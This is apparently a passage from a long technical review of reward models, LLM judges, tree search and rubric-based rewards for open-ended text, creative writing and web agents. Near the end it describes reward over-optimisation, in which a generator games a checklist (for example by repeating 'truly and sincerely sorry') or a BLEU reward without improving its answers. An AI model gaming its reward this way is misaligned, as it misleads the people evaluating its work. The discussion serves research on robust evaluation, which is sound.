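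The simplest defence against false signals is to select less aggressively by lowering n, w or λ. Another is to stop looking for the maximum. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still uses ARGS and best-of-n as baselines, but it also includes a form of rejection sampling in which a reward threshold defines the desired quality. It sets w to 1.0 for the Helpful and Harmless data and 0.5 for four other benchmarks, so the strength of the steering still needs adjusting for each task.

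These measures limit the damage from a bad score but don't make the score more accurate. Generative reward models are meant to do that by writing a critique of the replies before giving a verdict.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a generative reward model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model picks the better answer, but its stated reason is that both are accurate and this one has a clearer structure. The human reviewer had preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

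Models often reach the correct verdict with a flawed critique. Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset with written human feedback, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the similarity. The rate of correct verdicts with flawed critiques was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model built for this purpose. This was rare in mathematics, because a wrong method seldom produces the right number, whereas a random guess between two replies is right half the time.

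This matters for training because the usual reward depends only on the verdict and so reinforces bad critiques along with good ones. Wang and colleagues instead give 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right one, and a bonus if the critique also makes the same main points as the human reviewer's. With two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this produced better reward models than training on verdicts alone.

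The human critique matters because models are poor at judging critiques without one. On 49 examples that the researchers labelled themselves, GPT-5 mini judged 49% of critiques correctly when it assessed them directly and 86% when it compared their main points with the human critique. Having a reference also made judging mathematics answers much easier. Few datasets include human critiques, so Wang and colleagues also train a second model to predict the bonus when there is no human critique. They keep updating this model during training because the critiques it scores change as the reward model improves.

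All of this concerns pairs of finished replies. Such a model would be too slow to steer each token, since ARGS scores 1,280 partial replies to write 128 tokens when it considers ten candidates per position. The model is better suited to re-ranking complete replies or grading rollouts used to train a faster value model.

### Marginal compared with what?

Wei and colleagues cite no source for their judgement that search typically brings only "marginal improvements over strong decoding baselines" to open-ended text. They do support their warning about imperfect rewards, citing Gao, Schulman and Hilton, and Chen and colleagues' work on evaluator accuracy. When the reward model is weak, they often prefer re-ranking or a vote among a few samples. Their survey wrongly lists ARGS among methods that use MCTS to generate training data, though it neither uses MCTS nor generates training data.

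Whether the survey's judgement holds depends heavily on the baseline. In Rashid and colleagues' table, every kind of guidance raised the average reward above that of a single unguided reply. Guidance was about level with best-of-10 on summaries but well behind it on the two conversational tasks. PPO-MCTS gained only 0.03 in average reward on dialogue. These results support the survey's judgement for helpfulness.

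TS-LLM's preference task is the best evidence against it. MCTS scored 0.70 higher than the best of about ten samples, using 186 passes through the generator instead of 580. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size means people would prefer the search's reply about 67% of the time. But no people judged the replies, the text was at most 64 tokens long, and the generator was a small GPT-2 model whose ordinary replies left a lot of room for improvement.

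A fairer test would give search and best-of-n the same total computation, including evaluation, and have people compare the finished replies. Stronger generators could favor either method. They are better at following up a clarifying question, which makes the opening worth keeping, but they also write good complete replies more often, which makes best-of-n harder to beat.

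## Creative writing, judged by votes and trained preference models

Yao and colleagues also tested Tree of Thoughts on a short writing task. GPT-4 received four sentences from a random sentence generator and had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of the sentences. A program can check the endings, but not whether the passage reads as one story or as four paragraphs that each change subject abruptly to reach the required sentence. GPT-4 usually got the endings right, so Yao and colleagues measured only coherence.

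### Five plans, then five passages

The search has two levels. GPT-4 first writes five short plans for the passage. A second prompt, run five times, asks GPT-4 to analyse the plans and choose the most promising, and the search keeps the plan with the most votes. GPT-4 then writes five passages from that plan, and five more votes choose the output. Only the votes on plans evaluate an unfinished answer. The passages are already finished, so voting on them amounts to best-of-5 with a prompted evaluator.

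In Game of 24, GPT-4 could label each state separately because the remaining numbers either can make 24 or can't. Whether a writing plan deserves a 6 or a 7 has no such definite answer, so Yao and colleagues considered it more natural to compare candidates when success is hard to score directly. Scoring plans separately could also give five plans the same score of 7, leaving the search no basis for choosing among them. And if the four required sentences are awkward to combine, every plan's score could drop without any change in which plan is best.

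Repeating the vote, like adding rollouts scored by a biased judge, reduces random error but not bias. If GPT-4 picks the better of two plans 60% of the time, a majority of five independent votes will pick it 68% of the time. But if GPT-4 tends to prefer the worse plan because it sounds more dramatic, extra votes make that plan more likely to win.

### GPT-4 as writer, voter and examiner

GPT-4 also graded the finished passages from 1 to 10. The table gives the averages over 100 sets of sentences.

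| Method | Coherence |
|---|---|
| Writing the passage directly | 6.19 |
| Chain of thought (one plan, then one passage) | 6.93 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 7.56 |
| Writing directly, then revising | 7.67 |
| Tree of Thoughts, then revising | 7.91 |

With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, the first three methods came in the same order, at 4.47, 5.16 and 6.62.

GPT-4 wrote the passages, voted on them during the search and graded the results, so the search had already selected for the grader's preferences. The only independent check came from some of the paper's authors, who compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the search in 41 pairs and chain of thought in 21, and found the other 38 similarly coherent. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The improvement seems real, though the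 judges were a few researchers with an interest in the result.

It is less clear that voting on plans caused the gain. A search cost about $0.32, compared with $0.07 for chain of thought, mainly because it wrote five passages. The chain-of-thought score of 6.93 is an average for single passages, so some of the gain may come from choosing the best of five. Yao and colleagues could have tested this by having GPT-4 write one passage from each of five plans, without voting on the plans, and then vote on the passages.

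Revising passages without a tree search earned slightly higher grades from GPT-4 than the search did, but the human judges did not compare the two methods. GPT-4 rewrote its own passage up to five times, stopping once it judged the passage "perfectly coherent". Like AlphaEvolve, which edits complete programs, this method evaluates only complete drafts, so it does not need to predict how well a plan will turn out.

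### Which stories Reddit readers upvoted

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests how closely such judges agree with readers. It uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for those they like. The test set contains 2,480 pairs of stories that answer the same prompt, and the training set contains 43,827 pairs. The story with more upvotes counts as the preferred one.

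Upvotes also depend on how long a story has been online, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the story with more upvotes was posted later. They excluded stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with similar totals. The preferred story was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This filtering mattered more than the number of pairs. A small reward model trained without the posting-time rule reached only about 65% accuracy, despite having far more training pairs. When story lengths weren't balanced, it reached about 70% and strongly favoured longer stories.

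The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the upvotes on 73% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 agreed on 70%, and the smallest open models on less than 60%. Two kinds of trained reward model reached 78%: a Bradley-Terry model, which scores each story separately, and a generative model, which reads both stories and outputs only the letter of the better one. When Fein and colleagues trained the generative model to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell to 72%.

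They also read 50 of the pairs themselves. The winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while many losers felt dry. Some losing stories were incoherent, but this wasn't typical. A judge that measured only coherence, as in the Tree of Thoughts experiment, would therefore miss much of what these readers cared about.

Best-of-n and search need a judge for stories a language model has just written. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their Bradley-Terry model picked the best and the worst. Crowdworkers who compared the two chose the model's top-ranked story 57% of the time and its bottom-ranked story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

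Fein and colleagues describe this as consistent alignment with human preferences, which seems too strong. The best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart, and best-of-64 would improve even less on an ordinary story than on the worst one. The reward model may have struggled because it learned from human-written stories, or the GPT stories may have been so alike that readers had no strong preference.

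### Two more tests of story judges

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test of 1,133 items, each with one preferred story and three others, so a random choice would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o, the best existing judge, was right 66.3% of the time, but several general reward models did worse than chance. Xia and colleagues also trained their own reward model on about 100,000 pairs. It reached 75.0% when built on a Qwen model, but only 61.4% on a Llama model of the same size. For most of the machine-written stories, four language models produced the ranking and people then verified it, so the test partly measures agreement with other models.

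Xia and colleagues also tested their reward models on best-of-16. A Llama model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and human annotators ranked all 16. When one of the new reward models and an older one each picked a story, the new model's choice ranked lower in fewer than 30% of cases. This is better evidence than agreement on a fixed test set, because it compares the stories that best-of-n would output. They suggest using their models in MCTS too, but did not test this.

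In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters judged 500 pairs of stories. The paper's generative reward model, which writes an analysis of both stories before choosing one, agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3% of the pairs. A Bradley-Terry model of the same size agreed on 54.1%.

| Test | Source of preferences | Best prompted judge | Best trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
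| Fein and colleagues, two stories | Reddit upvotes | 73% | 78% |
| Xia and colleagues, four stories | Language models and human annotators | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Li and colleagues, two stories | Screenwriters | 62.0% | 68.3% |

Trained judges did better in all three tests, by five to nine percentage points. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for judging advice to writers. Its trained models' scores correlated at 0.43 with human ratings of how constructive the advice was, compared with 0.38 for a group of prompted judges.

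Having a judge reason before its verdict helped with the screenwriters' preferences but hurt with Reddit's. The Bradley-Terry model in *LitBench* had tens of thousands of pairs labeled by readers. Li and colleagues had just over 4,000 pairs from screenwriters and added pairs on which several language models agreed. Perhaps written reasoning helps most when human labels are scarce, but the readers and the stories also differed between the studies.

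### A safe plan or a risky one

A judge that agrees perfectly with readers on finished stories might still fail to choose the best plan. A plan may sound dull and still lead to a good passage, or it may include a twist that the generator can't write well. As with half-written replies, the plan's value depends on the generator that finishes the text.

Which plan is better also depends on how well the second vote judges the finished passages. Suppose the search writes five passages from a plan and keeps one. Plan A leads to five passages that readers would all rate 7, while plan B leads to passages rated 5, 5, 6, 7 and 9. If the second vote always picks the best passage, plan B is better because it gives a 9. If the vote picks at random, plan A is better because its average is 7, compared with 6.4 for plan B.

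One could test this directly by writing many passages from each plan, having readers rank them, and checking whether the votes had picked the plan that produced the best passages. Yao and colleagues did not do this. In *LitBench*, prompted judges were more often right when their explanations discussed the plot. This is mildly encouraging, because the plot is what a plan contains.

*THOUGHTSCULPT* (Chi, Yang and Klein, 2024) searches over story outlines. A language model criticises each item of an outline, scores the whole outline from 1 to 10 for how interesting it is, and rewrites it. Monte Carlo tree search decides which version to revise next. Crowdworkers compared 100 pairs of outlines and preferred THOUGHTSCULPT's to those from Tree of Thoughts or plain revision, but they read only the outlines. Chi and colleagues argue that a dull outline is unlikely to become a captivating story. That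 is plausible, but an interesting outline could still become a dull story.

Chi and colleagues trained their automatic judge to recognise whether GPT-3.5 had been asked for an interesting outline or a boring one. The judge rated 89.9% of the new method's outlines as interesting when GPT-3.5 did the revising, but only 65.0% when the stronger GPT-4 did. They suspect the gap arose because the judge had learned from GPT-3.5's outlines. It may have learned how GPT-3.5 writes when asked to be interesting, which is not quite the same as what interests readers.

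The screenwriters' comparisons are closer to what a search needs because each pair offered two continuations of the same earlier plot, with the same characters and outline, like sibling states in a search tree. But the screenwriters judged the continuations as written, and a good scene can make the rest of the story hard to write.

### Fifty drafts with their scores

Judges can also improve writing when they score only finished passages. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) returns to the task with four given sentences. GPT-4.1 writes a passage, and the same model, with a different prompt, scores its coherence from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a fixed reference text. The next prompt includes all the earlier passages with their scores. Successive prompts alternate between asking for something different and asking for an improvement on the best attempts. The paper calls this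 in-context reinforcement learning, because the model responds to rewards although its parameters never change.

After 50 rounds, the new method won 59% of comparisons with Reflexion and 86% with Self-Refine, two methods in which the model criticises its own drafts in words. It won 78% against a single answer with long reasoning, and 94% against the highest-scoring of 50 separate passages. The comparisons used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model chooses between two texts, with a correction for length.

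The last two figures suggest that best-of-50 did worse than one carefully considered answer, although Song and colleagues did not compare them directly. One possible reason is that many of the 50 passages tied for the top score. Showing the scores as feedback did seem to help, because asking for different passages without them gave much worse results, at least by GPT-4.1's own measure of coherence.

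No human readers judged these passages. Song and colleagues cite a correlation of up to 0.98 between AlpacaEval and human judgements, but that figure isn't specific to this kind of writing. The advantage also varied with the model. The method beat Self-Refine by only 54% to 46% with Qwen3-32B, and lost 48% to 52% with Microsoft's Phi-4.

### Training a writer on a judge's verdicts

Li and colleagues used their reward model to train a story generator, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. The generator wrote a group of stories for each outline. The researchers picked one story from each group at random as a reference, then gave each of the others +1 if the reward model preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. On 300 new prompts, human annotators preferred the trained model's stories 59.1% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25.4% of the time.

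They also trained the generator in the same way with the Bradley-Terry model as judge. Annotators preferred the stories from the version trained with the generative judge in 62.7% of comparisons. So a judge that agreed with screenwriters on only two pairs out of three was still useful for training, and clearly more useful than one close to chance. A judge's errors can partly cancel out over thousands of stories in training, but not when a search picks a single story for one user.

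Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, compared a prompted judge with a trained reward model on a much narrower task, writing Chinese greetings for festivals and other occasions. They improved the judge's prompt over repeated rounds. In each round, another model wrote greetings that were hard to recognise as poor, and a third analysed the judge's mistakes. When the prompted judge supplied the rewards, human experts rated as excellent 95.0% of greetings for common occasions and 92.4% for less common ones. When the reward model supplied them, the figures were 94.6% and 91.2%.

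Wei and colleagues conclude that the prompted judge produces better writing, but these gaps are very small. The judge has a clearer practical advantage, because it worked without first training the generator on example greetings. Training with the reward model failed to converge without that step. Greetings are short and conventional, so success at writing them is weak evidence that the method would work for stories.

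### Five out of five for every machine-written story

Judges may also prefer text that resembles their own. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses 100 stories by people from the same Reddit forum and 100 by five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers and one open-source language model rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without being told who wrote each story.

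Readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. The model gave the human stories 4.90 and every machine story the maximum of 5. It also gave all the machine stories top marks for originality, fluency and three other qualities. A search using these scores to choose among machine-written stories would choose at random.

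The model's scores varied more on the human stories but still agreed poorly with readers' scores. The rank correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The model's creativity ratings mostly followed how detailed a story was, while readers' ratings were more closely linked to novelty, surprise and value.

Tutone and colleagues tried seven programmed measures, the closest thing to a rule-based checker for creativity, and these did no better. One, the Creativity Index, measures how much of a text consists of word sequences that don't appear on the web. Its correlation with readers' ratings of creativity was 0.07.

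Tutone and colleagues call the model's preference a self-preference bias. But they used only one judge, so they couldn't tell whether it favoured its own style or machine prose in general. Xia and colleagues found a general preference for machine prose in many reward models, which were much less accurate when the preferred story was by a person and the others by language models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "self-preference" only for judges that favour their own responses, and investigates whether changing the style of the responses reduces it.

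One model usually writes all the candidates in a search, so a judge's preference for that model's prose affects the ranking only when some candidates are more typical of the model than others. The judge then favours the most typical ones, and the search discards the unusual stories it was supposed to find.

Even an accurate judge can make stories more alike. Suppose 55% of readers prefer a story with a twist ending and 45% prefer one without. A Bradley-Terry model that learns this will add ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 to the score of every story with a twist. If half of the generator's stories have a twist and the stories are otherwise equally good, best-of-5 will choose one with a twist 97% of the time, so 45% of readers will almost always get the ending they like less.

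Tutone and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models made writing more uniform, and warn that training on such judges' verdicts could make this worse. Comparing stories in pairs, as most of these experiments did, can't detect this loss of variety, because each story may beat its rival even if all the winners have the same plot. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare the winners with one another.

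## Rubrics and checklists that split an open-ended goal into checkable items

A rubric replaces a single verdict on a whole story with a list of separate criteria. Each criterion is judged on its own, and the results are combined into a score. Some criteria may be exact enough for a program to check, as the rules of Sudoku are, and a language model judges the rest.

### An apology in 150 words

Suppose a shop wants an apology email of at most 150 words that names the delay, offers a refund and sounds sincere. The checklist has four items. A program can count the words and search for "delay" or "late" and for "refund", but a judge has to decide whether the email sounds sincere.

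This draft passes all three programmed items:

> We are sorry if you felt inconvenienced by the delay to your order. Most customers understand that delays happen at busy times, and our tracking page explained this clearly. You may request a refund by completing form 12B within three working days. We trust that this resolves the matter and look forward to your next purchase.

The answer uses 56 words, and few customers would feel better after reading it. The refund check only looks for the word "refund", so it would also accept "we cannot offer a refund". A model judge is less likely to make that mistake, so it may be worth using one even for an item that looks simple enough for a program to check.

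After the first sentence, the draft has mentioned the delay, and it will keep passing that item as long as the search only adds text. The refund item is still open. The draft is within the word limit, but later sentences could push it over. Sincerity is the hardest item to judge this early. "We are sorry if you felt inconvenienced" sounds grudging, but the next sentence might change how it reads, as in "That is what our template says, and you deserve better."

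*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) allows a program to discard unfinished text if the search only adds to the text and a broken constraint stays broken, the same two conditions as in Sudoku. Of the four checklist items for the email, only the word limit meets both conditions, and it has the least to do with a good apology.

### Twenty-five kinds of instruction

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called IFEval entirely from instructions that a program can check. They identified 25 types, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times, and wrote about 500 prompts that each contain one or more of these instructions. They wanted to avoid human ratings, which are slow and hard to reproduce, and model judges, which may be biased.

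Researchers can count results by prompt, where a reply passes only if it follows every instruction, or by individual instruction. A model that follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently of the others, will pass only about 73% of prompts with three instructions.

In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), selecting better training examples improved models on tests of knowledge and answer quality but not on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. Training on the full dataset did best on IFEval. Following checkable instructions and writing good answers therefore seem to be partly separate skills, and a high score on items checked by a program is weak evidence of a good reply.

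The programs also depend on the language of the text. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a Chinese and English benchmark for models that read images, has rules that reflect differences between the two languages. According to the paper, CFBench, an earlier benchmark of realistic Chinese requests, relies mainly on a language model with a checklist.

### The rubric for one patient

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether rubrics could supply rewards for training a model. They had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, usually from a reference answer. One question gives the blood results of a patient who weighs 65 kg and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The rubric requires the answer to use the standard formula to get 780 milliequivalents, recommend giving only about 150, and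 explain why the patient should get less than the full amount. A program could find the two numbers but couldn't tell whether the explanation makes sense, so GPT-4o-mini judged every item.

One version of the reward is a weighted average:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets item j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the item's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a particular mistake. Another version, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, did better overall than the weighted average.

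The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one experiment, they trained on 3,500 of the conversations and tested on 1,000 others. In every method below, the judge gave a single mark.

| What the judge received, besides the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
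| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement came from the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed a judge with a reference answer, but the scores were close, at 32.0% and 31.7%. Rubrics written from reference answers had a more convincing lead and did about as well as rubrics written by physicians.

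In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so the trained model may partly have learned that judge's preferences. Gunjal and colleagues also tested the models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key. The model trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher there, in relative terms, than the one trained on plain marks, compared with up to 31% higher on HealthBench.

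They also tested the judges directly by pairing answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately altered versions. The rubric helped judges of every size prefer the approved answer, and helped small judges most. However, an altered answer may be easier to spot than the worse of two ordinary ones.

### Keywords from a good answer

If somebody has already written a good answer, a language model can turn parts of it into programmed checks. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR). Before training, GPT-4o-mini reads the reference answer, lists the points that any answer must cover, and picks short keywords for each. It also writes small Python functions that check stylistic features such as length and formatting, and gives each function a weight. During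 training, programs do all the scoring, and the reward is the average of a content score and a style score.

The content score for each point compares two lists, the keywords in the reference and those in the new answer, both in order of appearance:

score = (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of the longer list)

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both lists, with gaps allowed. Suppose the keywords in a reference apology are "nine days", "warehouse" and "refund". A draft with "nine days" and then "refund" scores 2/3, and the reverse order scores 1/3. Repeating a keyword doesn't help, because it makes the draft's list longer. A draft with "nine days" once and then "refund" six times scores 2/7.

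The phrase "nine days, warehouse, refund" scores 1 even though it isn't a sentence, and "we will send your money back" gets no credit for mentioning the refund. The style checks may catch the missing sentence structure. Jiang and colleagues reduce the problem of missed paraphrases by using three reference answers and taking the best match for each point.

They trained Qwen models on 10,000 prompts and averaged the results over five benchmarks of open-ended requests. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to follow instructions before. BLEU is a standard measure of how many word sequences a text shares with a reference.

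| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitating 10,000 reference answers | 36.3 |
| Imitating 100,000 reference answers | 38.5 |
| Reward from BLEU | 31.6 |
| Reward from a preference reward model | 37.3 |
| Reward from a rubric and a GPT-4o-mini judge | 37.2 |
| RLVRR | 39.8 |

RLVRR beat the reward model by 2.5 points, but about four fifths of that lead came from IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a reply meets stated constraints and are where programmed rewards should help most. When training started from a model that could already follow instructions, the lead was 1.9 points, and about two thirds of it came from the other three benchmarks, where language models judge the replies. So the programmed checks seem to have improved the replies in other ways too, not just in meeting constraints.

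The method adds only 0.71% to the computation needed for training with random rewards. It is less useful for a search on a new request, which comes without a reference answer, and a system that could write a good reference answer first would have little need for the search.

### Fit with the past, promise for the future

In one task in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a model builds an argument claim by claim. At each step, a controller module picks actions from a fixed menu, such as giving an example about existing bans on plastics. The generator then has to begin the next claim with matching words, such as "For example". An evaluator scores the unfinished arguments, and beam search keeps the best.

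The rubric for intermediate steps covers how well the new step fits the earlier ones and how good the final text is likely to be. The judge can assess the fit from existing text but has to predict the final quality, which is again V(s).

Bamberger and colleagues found that a language model used as the judge tends to give every good candidate a perfect score. They instead use a reranker, a model that answers yes or no to whether a draft meets the rubric. The score is the probability of "yes", so the search can still rank two drafts that would both get a "yes".

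The system's clearest gain came from making the generator start in different ways, not from the evaluator. On NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's answers are, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters wrote eight responses to each prompt. At a medium level of randomness, these included an average of 4.57 distinct kinds of response, compared with 3.33 for the best other method, and their quality score was also higher. The search took only one reasoning step and returned all eight responses, so the evaluator's scores affected neither the search nor the output.

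Tree of Thoughts used votes to choose between plans but did not test whether a plan can predict the quality of the finished text. Bamberger and colleagues tested this by generating 5,000 arguments and fitting a statistical model that predicted each argument's quality from its sequence of actions. They used the model to pick promising sequences that the search had not tried. Arguments written from these sequences won 78.7% of comparisons with arguments from random sequences and 68.0% of those with the top 5% of the original arguments. The model predicted quality better when it used the order of the actions as well as which actions appeared.

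Language models judged those comparisons. In a separate study with 288 people and 50 pairs of arguments for a plastics ban, the language-model judge agreed with the majority on 72.0% of pairs. Two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time, so there was no strong shared opinion for the judge to match. These results support planning by actions, but they don't measure how often the rubric's forecasts for unfinished arguments came true.

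### One click from the checkout

Progress is easier to judge in a web task than in an argument. A web agent is a language model that clicks and types to complete a task online, so its state includes the pages it has visited. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4o to evaluate these states. Given the task, screenshots and earlier actions, GPT-4o returned a verdict that counted as 1 if the task was complete, 0.5 if the agent was on the way to success and 0 otherwise. The state's value was the average of 20 sampled verdicts.

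Search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, which run on realistic copies of websites. Koh and colleagues compared evaluators on 200 of these tasks.

| Evaluator | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one verdict | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 verdicts | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 verdicts | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own test of success | 43.5% |

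The last evaluator only tests whether the goal has been reached, so it gives 0 to every unfinished state and can't rank them. It still did best, which suggests that the agent failed many tasks because GPT-4o misjudged whether they were complete.

Koh and colleagues also tried running several complete attempts and choosing one with the same evaluator. The success rate levelled off at about 30%, compared with 37.0% for the full search. With roughly equal computation, search completed 32.0% of tasks, but a two-point difference on 200 tasks could easily be due to chance.

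GPT-4o's verdict has only one middle value, so a page one click from the checkout and a page ten clicks away can both get 0.5. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, trained an evaluator that first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task. For each proposed action, it writes feedback and then judges every subgoal as "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". With L subgoals, the score is

r = (1/L) Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

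where P is the probability the evaluator gives to each label. If it is certain that two of four subgoals are complete, one is in progress and one hasn't been started, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625. The subgoals are deliberately broad. "Apply the filters" covers several clicks in any order, so the agent loses nothing by taking a different route from the human expert's.

The training data contained 40,000 comparisons between an expert's action and a rejected one. When GPT-4o-mini chose the actions, search guided by Web-Shepherd completed 34.55% of the tasks in WebArena-lite. That was 10.9 percentage points more than when GPT-4o-mini was also prompted to act as the evaluator, at a tenth of the cost. Kim and colleagues estimate that a tree search over WebArena's 812 tasks using only GPT-4o would cost about $14,000.

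Training seems to have mattered more than the checklist alone. In a test on WebArena, an evaluator had to pick the right action from five at every step of a task. GPT-4o-mini did so on 5% of tasks without a checklist and 15% with one, GPT-4o on 15% either way, and the larger version of Web-Shepherd on 85%. (The figures are all multiples of 5%, so there may have been only 20 tasks.) Kim and colleagues report that checklists improved this measure for every prompted model, but in several of their comparisons it stayed the same or fell slightly. Checklists did usually raise the right action's rank, and an evaluator trained without them did substantially worse.

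Kim and colleagues also argue that web agents need scores at every step because some actions are irreversible. For example, an agent can't book eight plane tickets and keep the best. But a search that carries out each action before scoring the result has the same problem. Koh and colleagues could return to an earlier state only by resetting the simulated site and repeating the earlier actions. For real sites, they suggest a classifier that blocks actions such as placing an order.

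### Four marks for "immulcifiers"

A rubric can omit important criteria or include irrelevant ones. One question in Gunjal and colleagues' science data asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (presumably a mistake for "emulsifiers") could affect solubility. The reference answer says only that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol, so the model that wrote the rubric had to invent most of its seven items. One item, which the model weighted 4 out of 5, requires the answer to explain how immulcifiers work. With the fixed weights used in training, this item would be worth 13% of the total reward, and an answer that pointed out the mistake might lose that credit.

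Leaving out criteria made results worse. A fixed list of general items, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question. In another test on HealthBench, a model trained with only the essential items scored 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for one trained with full rubrics.

The weights look arbitrary, and they can decide which of two drafts scores higher. With equal weights on the four items for the apology, the grudging draft, which fails only on sincerity, scores 0.75, and so does a warm draft that omits the refund. If sincerity counts three times as much as each other item, the grudging draft drops to 0.50 and the warm one rises to 0.83. A shop that considers the refund essential would want the grudging draft to rank higher.

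In training, though, the weights made little difference. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, a small change for a test on 1,000 conversations. Gunjal and colleagues still call fixed weighted sums brittle. Letting the judge combine the items avoids choosing weights but hides how much each item counted.

The more serious risk is over-optimisation, in which a generator learns to satisfy the checklist without writing better answers. For example, it could repeat in an email that the shop is "truly and sincerely sorry" until the judge accepts the apology as sincere. Over-optimisation is a less plausible explanation for the improvement on GPQA-Diamond, which is scored against an answer key, than for the larger improvement on HealthBench.

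A closely related failure occurred when Jiang and colleagues used BLEU as a reward. BLEU is an exact rule, but it measures how many word sequences an answer shares with the references, not how good the answer is. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on this reward gave an average score of 31.6, while training it simply to imitate reference answers gave 36.3. Presumably, the BLEU training increased the overlap in ways that did not make the answers better.

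One defence is to combine rubrics with exact checks where they exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that used exact rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, which worked better than using either alone. The survey also describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematics. These could catch a solution that reaches the correct answer, 1/4, by cancelling the sixes in 16/64.

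Another option is to revise the rubric during training. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, items about mistakes to avoid made no difference to the HealthBench score. They suspect that a model writing a rubric in advance can't easily predict which mistakes the generator will make. Someone who reads the generator's latest answers could add "does not blame the customer" after seeing the grudging apology. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites recent work on rubrics that evolve along with the model. Gunjal and colleagues also suggest changing the items' weights during training, with correctness counting most at first and style or safety counting more later, but they leave this to future work.

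If the checklist changes between rounds, a higher score may mean a better answer or an easier checklist, so researchers need a fixed test to tell which. If a language model writes the new items, it may miss the same faults as the judge, and the generator can then keep exploiting them.
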